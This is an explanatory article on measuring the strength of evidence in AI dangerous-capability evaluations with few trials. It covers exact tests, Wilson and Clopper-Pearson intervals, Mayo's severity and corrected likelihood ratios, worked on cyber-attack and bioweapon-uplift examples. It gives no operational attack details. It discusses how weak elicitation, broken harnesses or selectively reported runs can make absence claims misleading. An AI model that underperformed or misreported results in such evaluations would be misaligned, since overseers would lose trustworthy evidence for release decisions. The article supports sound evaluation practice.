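# Reporting the strength of evidence in AI safety evaluations with few trials

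## What a handful of trials is asked to show

An AI safety evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something dangerous, or tends to. Evaluators might check whether a model can break into a company's computer network without human help, or whether it can guide a beginner through making a pathogen. AI developers run such tests before releasing a model, and government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) run their own. The results inform decisions about whether to release the model and which safeguards to add.

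Many of these evaluations consist of very few trials, perhaps ten runs or three experts, but the people who publish them still have to state whether the capability is there. Statisticians have several rival ways of measuring how strongly so few results support such a statement, and these can give very different answers on the same data.

### Why the numbers are small

Evaluations of agents have few trials partly because each run can be long. An agent is a model that works through a task by itself in many steps, using software tools, and a hard task can take it most of a day. In November 2026 AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy, a simulated corporate network that the model had to break into unaided. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reported that the median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 in model usage.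 AISI made twelve runs between 10 and 13 November, too many to fit into four days one after another, so some must have overlapped.

Cost can limit the number of trials. Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) note in *HiBayES* that solving a single task in some benchmarks can cost hundreds of dollars. They designed their statistical framework partly for evaluations with fewer than 20 data points.

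People take longer than agents to complete a trial. An uplift trial compares people who have a model's help with people who do not, and a participant may need days to produce one result. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) describes a test by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, that had 8 to 10 people per group and gave participants up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a bioweapon. Laboratory work takes even longer. The trial in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) took eight weeks and 39 four-hour sessions in a biosafety laboratory.

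Expert graders are the scarcest of all. When Anthropic assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026, it asked specialists to rate, from 0 to 4, how much the model had helped them develop a catastrophic weapons scenario. Two of the chemistry experts found the model comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and a third gave it 0. *Review of the CB risk determination*, an outside assessment, counts three experts on the chemical side and perhaps fewer than ten overall. With three raters, one dissenter is a third of the sample, and nobody can tell from the ratings alone whether that person had bad luck, used the model poorly or judged it correctly.

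### Trials, rates and thresholds

A trial is one scored attempt, which may be an agent run, an answered question or one participant's result. It is a success if the behaviour of concern occurs and a failure otherwise, so success is usually undesirable. A rating from 0 to 4 fits this scheme only after the evaluator decides which ratings count as success.

The success rate, θ, is the probability that a model succeeds in one trial under the tested conditions. Evaluators can't observe θ directly. A model that succeeds in 2 of 8 trials has an observed proportion of 25%, but its success rate could easily be 15% or 40%.

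The words "under the tested conditions" cover the task, the scoring and the elicitation, which is the set of prompts, tools, fine-tuning and compute that the evaluator uses to bring out a model's best performance. A change in any of these can change θ. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, AISI capped each simulated network attack at 100 million tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. Performance was still rising at the cap, so the measured success rate applies only to that token limit, and AISI expected a higher rate with more tokens.

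To turn a success rate into a finding, the evaluator needs a threshold rate, which is the success rate, fixed before testing, at or above which a capability counts as present for the decision at hand. A presence claim is the claim that θ lies above the threshold rate, and an absence claim is the claim that it lies below. The appropriate threshold depends on the harm. A success rate of 2% may be alarming if an attacker can retry easily and unnoticed, whereas a step that allows only one attempt might justify a higher threshold. The evaluator has to set the threshold beforehand because someone who has seen the results can always choose one that supports the conclusion they prefer.

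Setting a threshold does not remove the uncertainty in a score. Luettgau and colleagues imagine a threshold at 25% correct answers and ask whether a model at 24.9% is harmless while one at 25.1% is risky. They answer that a percentage reported without its error gives no guidance so close to the threshold. Real scores can also fall close to a threshold, as when Claude Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 on a virology task for which Anthropic had set the mark of notable performance at 0.80.

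Most of the statistical methods also need a point null, a hypothesis that fixes the success rate θ at one exact value, such as 0.05. With an exact value, evaluators can calculate the probability of any given set of results. The hypothesis "θ is below 0.05" covers infinitely many rates, each giving the results their own probability, so it gives no single probability until evaluators decide how to combine them. Evaluators commonly set the point null at the threshold rate.

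### The binomial likelihood

For trials that end in success or failure, the calculation uses the binomial formula, which Luettgau and colleagues recommend for pass/fail evaluations. With n trials and k successes it is:

P(k successes in n trials, given θ) = C(n, k) × θᵏ × (1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

If the success rate is theta, the probability of k successes in n trials is the number of orders in which those successes could have occurred, written C(n, k), multiplied by theta once for each success and by one minus theta once for each failure.

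Suppose a model succeeds in 2 of 3 runs. This can happen in three orders, with the failure first, second or third. If the model's success rate θ is 0.5, each order has probability 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125, for a total of 0.375. If θ is 0.2, each order has probability 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.032, for a total of 0.096. Two successes in three runs are therefore fairly ordinary for a model with a 50% success rate and rather surprising for one with a 20% rate.

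That example fixes the data and varies the success rate θ. The formula then gives the likelihood, which is the probability of the observed data as a function of θ. For 2 successes in 3 runs, the likelihood is zero at θ = 0, rises to a peak at θ = 2/3 and falls back to zero at θ = 1.

The height of this curve at a given value of θ is the probability of the observed results if θ had that value. Newcomers often mistake it for the probability that θ has that value. Probabilities over all possible values of θ would have to add up to 1, but the area under this curve is 1/4. If a model succeeds in its only run, the likelihood of θ = 1 is 1, the highest value possible. This means that θ = 1 gives that result a higher probability than any other rate does, but no one should conclude from it that the model always succeeds.

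The formula also assumes that θ is the same in every trial and that the trials are independent. But ten runs on a single network are all affected by that network's quirks, and ten questions about a single virus all draw on the same literature. Ten trials that overlap like this can provide much less information than ten independent ones.

### Evidence, belief and decision

Given the data and the likelihood, a reader of the evaluation may want to know what the data are evidence for, what to believe about the model, or what to do about it. The statistician Richard Royall held that these are separate questions, according to *BREAKING THE (Royall) LAW! (of likelihood) (C)* (2014), a blog post critical of his wider approach. Safety reports tend to move from one question to the next without making the change explicit.

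The strength of evidence depends only on how much better one success rate, or range of rates, predicted the results than another did. The reader's earlier opinion of the model and the consequences of a mistake do not affect it.

Two readers can interpret the same test results correctly and still disagree about whether a model has a capability, because they began with different beliefs. Each reader should multiply their prior odds, the odds they gave before the test that the capability was present, by the strength of the evidence. If the results are ten times as probable when the capability is present as when it is absent, a reader who began with odds of 1 to 100 moves to 1 to 10, a probability of about 9%. A reader who began with even odds moves to 10 to 1, or about 91%.

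A decision also depends on the losses involved. Suppose that applying safeguards means a loss of 1 unit, and releasing a capable model without them means a loss of 50. If the safeguards prevent the 50-unit loss entirely, they are worth applying whenever the probability that the model has the capability exceeds 1 in 50, or 2%. Both readers would then apply them, despite their disagreement. If that loss were 5 units instead, the break-even probability would be 20%, and the readers would decide differently.

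Anthropic's treatment of Claude Mythos 5.1 shows that judging whether a model has a capability and deciding whether to take precautions are separate steps. One of the company's thresholds concerns whether a model could replace the rare specialists a team would need to develop novel chemical or biological weapons. The evidence included expert ratings, automated tests and an exercise in which five biologists worked with the model for 16 hours. Anthropic concluded that the model does not cross the threshold, but still restricted access to some of its biology capabilities, citing how advanced they were. These decisions are consistent, because a developer can think a capability is probably absent and still consider the precaution worthwhile.

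A 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, since replaced, went further and made the precaution a rule. If the company could not show that a model was sufficiently below a threshold, it would act as though the model had crossed it. Such a rule puts the burden of proof on the company but does not establish how strong the evidence is. The phrase "treated as having the capability" therefore does not mean that evaluators found the capability.

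Not everyone accepts that an evaluator should address all three questions. Likelihoodist statisticians want to measure relative evidence and leave belief out. *Likelihoods*, a textbook chapter, quotes two of them, Taper and Lele, who say they don't care what anyone believes, themselves included, and that "what we are interested in is what you can show." The same chapter contrasts them with the tradition of Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson, which is about how to act. Whichever school is right, there is a practical reason for safety reports to state the evidence separately. Regulators, developers and outside critics have different prior odds and weigh the consequences of a wrong decision differently, so they can reuse a result only if the publisher has not already mixed its own odds and weights into it.

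### What one success proves and what failures leave open

CeSIA's *Limitations*, a textbook chapter on AI evaluations, states the usual view that a test can confirm that a model has a capability but cannot conclusively prove that it lacks one.

Under the binomial formula, if the success rate θ is exactly zero, the probability of any success is zero, so one genuine success rules that value out. A model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts on average will still fail 100 times in a row with a probability of about 90%. More failures lower the highest success rate that remains plausible, but no finite number of them lowers it to zero.

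A success, however, shows only that the model can do the task under the tested conditions, not how often. One success in ten runs and one in ten thousand both show that it can, but only a rate can be compared with a threshold. The success also needs checking. In the Zero Energy test, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), a configuration error gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than AISI had intended. The break-ins were real, but they show only that the model can take over the network from a partial foothold.

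Repeating a failed trial with the same poor prompt also can't show whether the model would succeed with a better one. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt at Zero Energy, but Thesis9 relays AISI's caution that it might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompting. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) argues that regulators should make developers state and defend the assumptions behind their evaluations, including the assumption of adequate elicitation, and that many of these assumptions cannot yet be well justified. *What Did We Actually Measure?* (Batalis, 2026) draws on biochemistry to make a similar point, that an evaluation is an experiment and its result is specific to the conditions in which it was obtained.

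A claim that a model lacks a capability can also go out of date quickly. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview could not complete Cooling Tower, AISI's simulated attack on industrial control systems. AISI warned against reading this as inability, since the model had got stuck in the ordinary office-network part. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that by May a later checkpoint (training state) of the same model had solved it in 3 of 10 attempts. This does not prove the April result wrong, because the two checkpoints are different systems, but anyone who had assumed the result would hold for later checkpoints with the same name would have been wrong.

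### Two running examples

Two small data sets are enough to compare the statistical methods.

| | Successes | Runs | Threshold rate | Claim at issue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example A | 3 | 10 | 5% | Presence: θ is above 5% |
| Example B | 0 | 10 | 10% | Absence: θ is below 10% |

Example A uses counts from AISI's April test, in which Claude Mythos Preview completed a 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network in 3 of 10 attempts. The 5% threshold is hypothetical, as AISI did not set one. Example B is entirely hypothetical. The point null is θ = 0.05 in example A and θ = 0.10 in example B. In both examples, the evaluator fixed the number of runs at ten before starting, every run had the same success rate, and no run influenced another. Real evaluations often don't meet all of these conditions.

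## P-values and confidence intervals from few trials

The p-value, the most familiar measure of evidence in science, is the probability of getting data at least as extreme as those observed if the null hypothesis is true. In example A (3 successes in 10 runs, with a point null of θ = 0.05), only high counts support the presence claim, so the test is one-sided and "at least as extreme" means three or more successes.

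### An exact test of example A

The quickest route is to find the probability of fewer than three successes and subtract it from 1. With θ at 0.05, the binomial formula gives:

- no successes: 0.95¹⁰ = 0.59874
- one success: 10 × 0.05 × 0.95⁹ = 0.31512
- two successes: 45 × 0.05² × 0.95⁸ = 0.07463

These add up to about 0.9885, so the p-value is about 1 − 0.9885 = 0.0115. The test is exact because it uses the binomial formula rather than an approximation. The same p-value applies to the wider null hypothesis that θ is 5% or less, because a model with a lower rate would reach three successes even less often.

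A model with a 5% success rate would succeed three or more times in ten runs in about 1 evaluation in 87, which gives three successes a p-value of 0.0115. This is not the probability that the null hypothesis is true. Suppose evaluators test 1,000 models, of which 900 have a success rate of 5% and 100 have a rate of 20%. About 10 of the 900 and 32 of the 100 will succeed at least three times in ten runs. Roughly a quarter of the models with such results therefore have the 5% rate, even though each has a p-value of 0.0115 or less. The fraction depends on the mix of models tested, which the p-value calculation does not use.

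The p-value is also not a ratio of support, because its calculation doesn't compare how well two success rates explain the data. It also includes outcomes that didn't happen. At θ = 0.05, the probability of exactly three successes is 0.0105, and the rest of the 0.0115 comes from four to ten successes. The calculation assumes that the evaluator chose ten runs in advance, because stopping when the results look good changes the probabilities.

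### Why exact tests are cautious

Ten runs can produce only eleven different success counts, so the p-value moves in large jumps. In example A, one success has a p-value of 0.40, two have 0.086 and three have 0.0115. An evaluator who calls results "significant" when the p-value is 0.05 or less will need at least three successes, and will then raise a false alarm in only 1.15% of evaluations of a model at the threshold. The test is more conservative than the evaluator intended, so it misses more models that exceed the threshold.

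The mid-p correction makes the test less conservative by counting only half the probability of the observed result. For three successes, it subtracts 0.0052 from the p-value of 0.0115, leaving 0.0063. For two successes, it lowers the p-value from 0.086 to 0.049, so two successes now count as significant and the false-alarm rate rises to 8.6%, above the intended 5%.

A mid-p test can have a low average false-alarm rate and still exceed its stated level in some settings. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) tested statistical methods for the evalstats software package, partly by simulating comparisons of two systems on the same pass/fail items. On average, the exact test raised false alarms 1.0% of the time and detected 28% of real differences, while the mid-p version raised them 1.9% of the time and detected 33%. Arawjo recommends mid-p for these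 comparisons, although its false-alarm rate reached 7.7% in the worst simulated setting. For ten runs against a 5% threshold, the exact p-value is safer to publish because its false-alarm rate can't exceed the stated level.

### Three intervals for the same result

A p-value concerns one success rate, whereas a confidence interval gives a range of success rates. A method for 95% intervals should produce intervals that contain the true θ in 95% of repeated evaluations. The method's coverage is the proportion of intervals that actually contain θ.

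The textbook interval relies on the central limit theorem, which implies that averages of many independent trials follow a normal distribution. The interval is the observed proportion p̂ plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, where the standard error is √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n) and n is the number of trials. For 3 of 10, the standard error is 0.145 and the interval runs from about 2% to 58%.

The Wilson interval also uses the normal distribution, but it recalculates the standard error for each candidate value of θ. It contains every θ within 1.96 standard errors of the observed proportion, where the standard error is √(θ(1 − θ)/n). The Clopper-Pearson interval uses exact binomial tests. Its lower limit is the θ at which three or more successes would have a probability of 2.5%, and its upper limit is the θ at which three or fewer would have that probability. The last column of the table gives exact coverage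 for a model whose true success rate is 5%, the threshold in example A.

| Method | 95% interval, 3 of 10 | 95% interval, 0 of 10 | Coverage with ten runs when θ is 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 2% to 58% | 0% to 0% | 40% |
| Wilson | 11% to 60% | 0% to 28% | 91% |
| Clopper-Pearson | 7% to 65% | 0% to 31% | 99% |

When a model succeeds in 0 of 10 trials, the normal interval has zero width because the standard error estimated from the observed proportion is also zero. The interval wrongly implies certainty that the model can never succeed. This error is especially serious because ten failures are the result a developer would cite to show that a capability is absent. A model with a 5% success rate fails all ten trials 60% of the time, and each time this happens the normal interval misses the true rate. With one or two successes in ten, the interval includes impossible values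 below zero.

The choice of method can also change the conclusion. The normal interval for example A includes the 5% threshold, while the other two intervals exclude it, which is consistent with the exact p-value.

### Simulations of coverage

In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) measured how often different intervals contain the true success rate. They drew 100 success rates at random, with every rate from 0 to 1 equally likely, and generated 200 data sets for each rate at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions). Even with 100 questions, nominal 95% intervals based on the normal approximation contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time, and coverage was worse in smaller samples. Intervals from the bootstrap, which resamples the observed results many times, also fell short. Wilson intervals did well, as did Bayesian intervals with a uniform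 prior, which treats all success rates as equally likely beforehand. For 3 successes in 10 trials, that Bayesian interval runs from 11% to 61%, almost the same as Wilson's. Bowyer and colleagues recommend either of these two and consider Clopper-Pearson intervals wider than necessary.

The evalstats study of September 2026 reached a more negative conclusion about the normal interval, mainly because it deliberately included extreme success rates. Arawjo simulated pass/fail data at twelve fixed rates from 2% to 98%, with 2,000 data sets for each combination of rate and sample size.

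| Method | Average coverage, 15 trials | Average coverage, all sizes | Worst combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 69.1% | 82.6% | 16.6% |
| Wilson | 95.6% | 95.3% | 90.8% |
| Clopper-Pearson | 98.6% | 97.6% | 95.0% |

Simulated rates might not resemble real ones, so Arawjo also drew small samples from large benchmarks and treated the full-benchmark score as the true one. With samples of 15 items, the normal interval covered that score 84.9% of the time and the Wilson interval 96.1%. Success rates near zero are rare in ordinary benchmarks but common in evaluations of dangerous capabilities, so the simulated figures are probably closer to what a safety evaluator should expect.

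The two studies both recommend the Wilson interval for general use, and it is a sound choice for describing the likely range of a model's success rate. It is less suitable for testing whether that rate exceeds a low threshold. With ten runs, two successes raise Wilson's lower limit to 5.7%, just above a 5% threshold, but a model whose rate is exactly 5% will produce two or more successes 8.6% of the time. A 95% interval should err in that direction only about 2.5% of the time. An evaluator who wants to claim that a rate exceeds a threshold should therefore use the Clopper-Pearson limit, which keeps this error at or below 2.5% for every success rate.

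An estimate from ten runs is imprecise whichever interval method is used. The evalstats package doesn't report statistics for fewer than 15 items, though Arawjo says this cutoff is only loosely based on the simulations. A range of 7% to 65% is still worth publishing, because readers who see only "30%" are likely to assume a much narrower one.

### What a non-significant result leaves open

The power of a test is the probability that it gives a significant result when the true success rate is a given value above the threshold. In example A, a significant result requires at least three successes, so the power is the probability of getting three or more in ten runs. If the true rate is 10%, twice the threshold, the power is 7%. It is 32% at a true rate of 20% and 62% at 30%, and it doesn't pass 80%, the level researchers commonly aim for, until the true rate is about 40%. The evaluator would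 need at least 27 runs to have 80% power at a true rate of 20%.

The test will therefore miss a model with a true success rate of 20%, four times the threshold, in about two evaluations out of three. If the report then states that the success rate was "not significantly above 5%", readers may be reassured, although the test was likely to give that result even at a true rate of 20%.

A non-significant result can even be evidence that the capability is present. Two successes in ten are non-significant under the exact test, yet they are four times as probable at a success rate of 20% (0.302) as at 5% (0.075). *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (Patra and Jha, 2026), a review of a decade of statistical reform, warns against reading "not significant" as "no effect". To show that an effect is negligible, evaluators have to decide in advance what counts as negligible and then test whether the data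 rule out anything larger.

In Example B, the claim is that θ is below 10%, so the extreme results are the low counts. Ten failures in ten runs is the strongest support a ten-run evaluation can give this claim. But a model with a 10% success rate would fail ten times in a row with probability 0.9¹⁰, so the p-value is about 0.35. No result from ten runs could therefore establish this absence claim at the 5% level.

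When power is low, the results that reach significance also tend to exaggerate the effect. With ten runs, a result in example A is significant only if the observed proportion is at least 30%. If the true rate is 20%, the significant results will average 35%. Patra and Jha cite an analysis of 23,551 randomised medical trials, which estimated that effects are exaggerated, on average, at the p-values most often reported as significant. A developer who ran many small evaluations and publicised only the striking successes would overstate what the models can do, and publicising only the null results would understate it.

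### Does the same p-value always mean the same evidence?

Suppose another evaluator runs the same kind of test 100 times and sees 11 successes. The one-sided p-value against θ = 0.05 is again 0.0115. Critics of p-values argue that the two results are not equally strong evidence, and that p-values therefore can't measure the strength of evidence.

*On the Logic (plus some history and philosophy) of Statistical Tests* (2018) describes two opposing views, discussed by Richard Royall in 1986, on how sample size affects the strength of the evidence a p-value provides. One is that a given p-value is usually stronger evidence of a real difference when it comes from a large trial. The other is that rejecting the null hypothesis with few cases suggests a larger effect.

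Both can be right, because the answer depends on which rival success rate is compared with 5%. If the rival is 20%, 3 of 10 is about 19 times as probable under the rival as under 5%, while 11 of 100 is about equally probable under both. If the rival is 10%, 3 of 10 is about 5 times as probable under the rival as under 5%, and 11 of 100 is about 17 times as probable. The small sample is therefore better evidence for a large departure from the null hypothesis, and the large sample for a modest one. The p-value doesn't reflect this difference because it is calculated without a rival rate.

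Another complaint about p-values is that they don't make misleading results rarer as an evaluation grows. *Statistical inference optimized with respect to the observed sample* (2010) points out that when a point null is true, the distribution of p-values is the same at every sample size. With whole-number counts the distribution shifts a little, but not in a way that makes false alarms rarer. At the 5% level, the exact test in example A gives a false alarm 1.2% of the time with ten runs and 2.8% with a hundred.

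The most famous version of the charge comes from Lindley (1957), who showed that a result can be significant at the 5% level while the null hypothesis still has a 95% probability of being true. This happens in large samples when the prior probability under the alternative hypothesis is spread over a wide range of values. Most of those values fit the data badly, so the data are less likely on average under the alternative than under the null.

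That example has little bearing on ten runs, and the customary reading of p-values may be least misleading in small evaluations. *Extracting Bayesian Evidence from Frequentist p-Values* (2026) converts p-values into approximate Bayes factors and finds that the usual verbal labels, such as "strong" for a p-value below 0.01, agree with the labels for the corresponding Bayes factors only when the effective sample size is about 8. In larger samples, the same p-value is weaker evidence. This result depends on a particular prior, and such approximations are rough for success rates near zero, so it does not validate the p-value in example A. But it suggests that the greater danger is comparing p-values from a ten-run agent evaluation and a thousand-question benchmark as though they were on the same scale.

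*To P or not to P* (2013) defends p-values as summaries of evidence, but accepts that their meaning varies with sample size and concludes that authors should always report both. For the tests it examined, the p-value and sample size together determine the whole likelihood function. In a pass/fail evaluation, the counts determine it more directly. A reader who knows that a model succeeded in 3 of 10 runs can calculate any of these measures, while one who has only "p = 0.0115" can't tell whether the result was 3 of 10 or 11 of 100. Ranking by p-value is still reasonable among evaluations of the same size and design. *The evidence contained in the p-value is context-dependent* (2022), though critical of p-values, agrees that a lower one means more evidence against the null hypothesis when all else is equal.

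### Mayo's defence: how severely was the claim tested?

In *Severe Testing*, the philosopher Deborah Mayo rejects the critics' standard for judging p-values. On her account, data are evidence for a claim only if the claim has passed a severe test, meaning one that would probably have given a worse result if the claim were false. In her blog post *p values overstate the evidence against the null legit or fallacious* (2016), she counts disagreements between p-values and Bayesian probabilities against the Bayesian probabilities. She adds that the statisticians Casella and Roger Berger reconciled the two for one-sided tests, such as the one in Example A, when the priors are sensible.

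Mayo answers the sample-size objection by testing more than one claim. A small p-value indicates only some excess over the null hypothesis, so she recommends calculating how severely the data test claims of larger and larger excesses. In her example, 100 measurements of water temperature average 152 degrees, with a standard error of 1. The claim that the true mean exceeds 151 has a severity of 0.84, because a mean of exactly 151 would have produced a lower average 84% of the time. The claim that it exceeds 153 has a severity of only 0.16.

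For pass/fail runs, the severity of the claim that θ exceeds some value is the probability that the evaluator would have seen fewer successes than they did if θ were exactly that value. By this measure, the two results with the same p-value are quite different.

| Claim | Severity, 3 of 10 | Severity, 11 of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| θ is above 5% | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| θ is above 10% | 0.93 | 0.58 |
| θ is above 20% | 0.68 | 0.01 |

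The ten-run result gives good grounds for concluding that the rate is above 10%, but not that it is above 20%. The hundred-run result supports a rate above 5%, but not one much higher. The numbers behind these conclusions describe how often the test would have given a less favourable result if the claim were only just false, not the probability that the claim is true.

The table also shows that when a test has low power against a certain rate, a result that is only just significant is good evidence that the true rate is higher. *Power howlers return as criticisms of severity*, another of Mayo's posts, treats the common opposite view as a blunder. In example A the power against a 10% rate is 7%, so a model with that rate would rarely achieve three successes. Seeing three is therefore a good indication that the rate is above 10%, with a severity of 0.93. This holds for a single evaluation planned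 in advance and reported whatever its outcome, but not for one picked out because it was significant.

Severity applies to absence claims too. After 0 successes in 10 trials, the severity of the claim that θ is below some value is the probability of at least one success if θ were exactly that value. It is 0.65 for "below 10%", 0.89 for "below 20%" and 0.97 for "below 30%". The ten failures in example B are therefore fair evidence that the model succeeds less than 30% of the time, but poor evidence that it succeeds less than 10% of the time. Reporting several severities is more useful than reporting "not significant", particularly when readers disagree about where the threshold should be.

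Van Dongen, Sprenger and Wagenmakers, whose Bayesian account of severity Mayo disputes, object that the severity of such a claim does not depend on which value was the null hypothesis. The severity of "θ is above 10%" is 0.93 whether the null hypothesis was 5% or 1%. For safety evaluations, this seems more of a convenience than a defect, since a regulator with a stricter threshold can use the same table.

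Mayo's strongest argument concerns how evaluators obtained the result. If they run a model ten times on each of 20 tasks, and the true success rate is 5% on every task, the chance that at least one task shows three or more successes is about 21%. If they report only the task with the most successes, the likelihood for that task is the same as if it had been the only one tested, so a measure based on that likelihood alone does not account for the selection. A Bayesian can respond by giving the selected claim a lower prior probability. Mayo replies that the fault lies in the procedure, which makes impressive results easy to find however plausible the claim was beforehand. Readers can correct for the search only if the evaluators disclose it, so the report should include the other 19 tasks whichever school of statistics the evaluators follow.

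The critics are right that a p-value alone does not measure the strength of evidence, and that p-values from evaluations of different sizes should not be compared. But the likelihood of 3 successes in 10 runs doesn't show how many tasks the evaluators tried, or whether the test could have found the capability at all. In a talk on AI, *Are Controversies in Statistics Relevant for Responsible AI/ML*, Mayo said that a claim lacks warrant if little or nothing has been done to detect its flaws. Suppose a software fault had prevented the agent in example B from sending any commands. It would have failed all ten runs whatever its abilities, and the true severity of the absence claim would be zero, not the 0.65 that the formula gives.

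## The maximum likelihood ratio and why it overstates evidence

A likelihood ratio is the probability of the observed data under one success rate divided by their probability under another. It is a fair measure of evidence if the evaluator chooses both rates before testing. If the evaluator chooses one of them after testing because it fits the results best, the ratio overstates the evidence for that rate.

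### Two rates chosen before testing

Suppose the evaluator in example A decides in advance to compare a success rate of 20% with the null rate of 5%. Each success is 0.20/0.05 = 4 times as probable at 20% as at 5%, and each failure is 0.80/0.95 = 0.842 times as probable. For three successes and seven failures, the likelihood ratio is 4³ × 0.842⁷, or about 19. The number of possible orders is the same factor in both probabilities, so it cancels.

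Richard Royall treated the likelihood ratio as the measure of statistical evidence. He suggested 8 as a benchmark for fairly strong evidence and 32 for strong evidence. Chugg, Ramdas and Grünwald (2026) compare rival measures in *E-values as statistical evidence* and point out that a given ratio, unlike a p-value, means the same thing at every sample size.

The likelihood ratio depends on which rival rate is chosen for comparison. The three successes that favour 20% over 5% by 19 to 1 also favour 5% over 80% by 13 to 1. A report that gives a likelihood ratio should therefore name the rival rate and justify it, perhaps as the lowest success rate at which an attacker would find the model useful.

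Royall's approach limits the probability of misleading results. If the null hypothesis is true, the probability of a ratio of k or more against it is at most 1/k. This is because every result with such a ratio is at least k times as probable under the rival as under the null. The total probability of these results under the rival can't exceed 1, so their total probability under the null can't exceed 1/k.

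The actual risk is often much lower than the 12.5% bound. In example A, the likelihood ratio for 20% against 5% reaches 8 only if the model succeeds at least three times, which a model with a 5% success rate does 1.15% of the time. For large samples, *Likelihood Based Study Designs for Time-to-Event Endpoints* (2017) approximates the risk of a misleading ratio of 8 or more as about 2% for the rival hypothesis that makes this risk highest.

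The evaluator can also replace the single rival rate with any prior chosen in advance. *A Bayes Factor Framework for Unified Parameter Estimation and Hypothesis Testing* (2024) notes that the bound still holds even if the evaluator checks the results after every run. The bound fails if the binomial formula is wrong for the data, for instance because one run influenced the next.

### Letting the results choose the rival

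The presence claim in example A is that the success rate is above 5%, which doesn't specify a rate to compare with 5%. A common solution is to use the rate that fits the data best, which for pass/fail runs is the observed proportion of successes. The resulting ratio is called the maximum likelihood ratio. In example A the best-fitting rate is 30%, so each success multiplies the ratio by 0.30/0.05 = 6 and each failure multiplies it by 0.70/0.95 = 0.737. The ratio is 6³ × 0.737⁷, or about 25.5.

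No other single rate can produce a higher ratio against 5%, and neither can any prior. A Bayes factor against a point null averages the likelihood over a prior, and an average can't exceed the largest value that goes into it. If L(θ) is the likelihood, π(θ) the prior, θ₀ the null rate and θ̂ the observed proportion, then:

Bayes factor = ∫ L(θ) π(θ) dθ / L(θ₀) ≤ L(θ̂) ∫ π(θ) dθ / L(θ₀) = L(θ̂) / L(θ₀)

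The inequality holds because L(θ) is never greater than L(θ̂), and the last step holds because a prior's probabilities add up to 1. Berger and Sellke state this result as a theorem in *Testing a Point Null Hypothesis* (1987) and credit it to Edwards, Lindman and Savage (1963).

The Bayes factor in example A equals the maximum only if the prior puts all its probability on a rate of exactly 30%. Hardly any evaluator would have held that prior before seeing three successes in ten runs. A uniform prior gives a Bayes factor of 8.7, about a third of the maximum. A reader who began with odds of 1 to 100 that the capability was present would reach a probability of 8% with the uniform prior, but 20% if they mistook the maximum for a Bayes factor.

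### How large is the overstatement?

The flaw is clearest with a single run and a null success rate of 50%. The best-fitting rate is 100% if the model succeeds and 0% if it fails. In both cases, that rate makes the observed result twice as probable as the null does. The maximum likelihood ratio is 2 either way, so the evaluator would report evidence against the null whatever the result.

A fair measure of evidence against a null hypothesis should average no more than 1 when that hypothesis is true. Statisticians call a non-negative measure with this property an e-value. Chugg and colleagues explain it as a bet in which someone who doubts the null stakes $1 and receives a payout that depends on the data. If the null is true, the payout averages at most $1 and the doubter can't expect to profit, so a large payout is a reason to distrust the null.

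A likelihood ratio between two rates chosen in advance passes this test. To find its average under the null, multiply the ratio for each possible result by the probability of that result under the null, then add up the products. The null probability cancels and leaves the probability under the rival:

Average = Σ P(k given θ₀) × P(k given θ₁) / P(k given θ₀) = Σ P(k given θ₁) = 1

The maximum likelihood ratio has a different rival for each result. The null probability still cancels, but what remains is the probability of each result under its own best-fitting rate:

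Average = Σ C(n, k) × (k/n)ᵏ × (1 − k/n)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, with k running from 0 to n and 0⁰ counted as 1

These probabilities come from different distributions, so they can add up to more than 1. For ten runs they are:

| Successes | Best-fitting rate | Probability of that count at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 10 | 0% or 100% | 1.000 each |
| 1 or 9 | 10% or 90% | 0.387 each |
| 2 or 8 | 20% or 80% | 0.302 each |
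| 3 or 7 | 30% or 70% | 0.267 each |
| 4 or 6 | 40% or 60% | 0.251 each |
| 5 | 50% | 0.246 |

The eleven values add up to about 4.66. The null rate cancels out of the sum, so the average is the same for every null rate strictly between 0 and 1. A fair price for a ticket that pays the maximum likelihood ratio in dollars would therefore be about $4.66, not $1.

Dividing the maximum likelihood ratio by this average corrects the overstatement. In example A, 25.5/4.66 gives a valid e-value of about 5.5, provided the evaluator fixed the number of runs in advance. An evaluator interested only in rates above 5% can get a slightly higher e-value by restricting the best-fitting rate to that range. Zero successes then no longer count as evidence against the null, so the average falls to 4.26 and the e-value rises to 6.0.

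The correction grows with the number of runs, because more possible results mean more rival hypotheses to choose from. The average is about 13 for 100 runs and 40 for 1,000. A result of 11 successes in 100 runs has the same p-value as example A and a maximum likelihood ratio of 17.6 against a 5% success rate. The correction reduces that ratio to 1.3.

### When the overstatement does harm

Although the average is above 1, a single planned evaluation will not produce large ratios too often. In example A, three or more successes give a ratio of at least 25.5 for a rival rate of 30%. By Royall's bound, a model with a 5% success rate gets three or more successes at most 1/25.5 (3.9%) of the time, and the exact probability is 1.15%. The same argument works for any other count that gives an observed rate above the null rate. An evaluator who uses the maximum only to decide whether to raise an alarm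 after one planned test therefore has the same bound on false alarms as one who chose the rival rate in advance.

Readers can combine results from independent evaluations by multiplying the likelihood ratios if the rates are the same throughout. Chugg and colleagues point out that this does not work for maximised likelihood ratios, because the best-fitting rate can change from one sample to the next.

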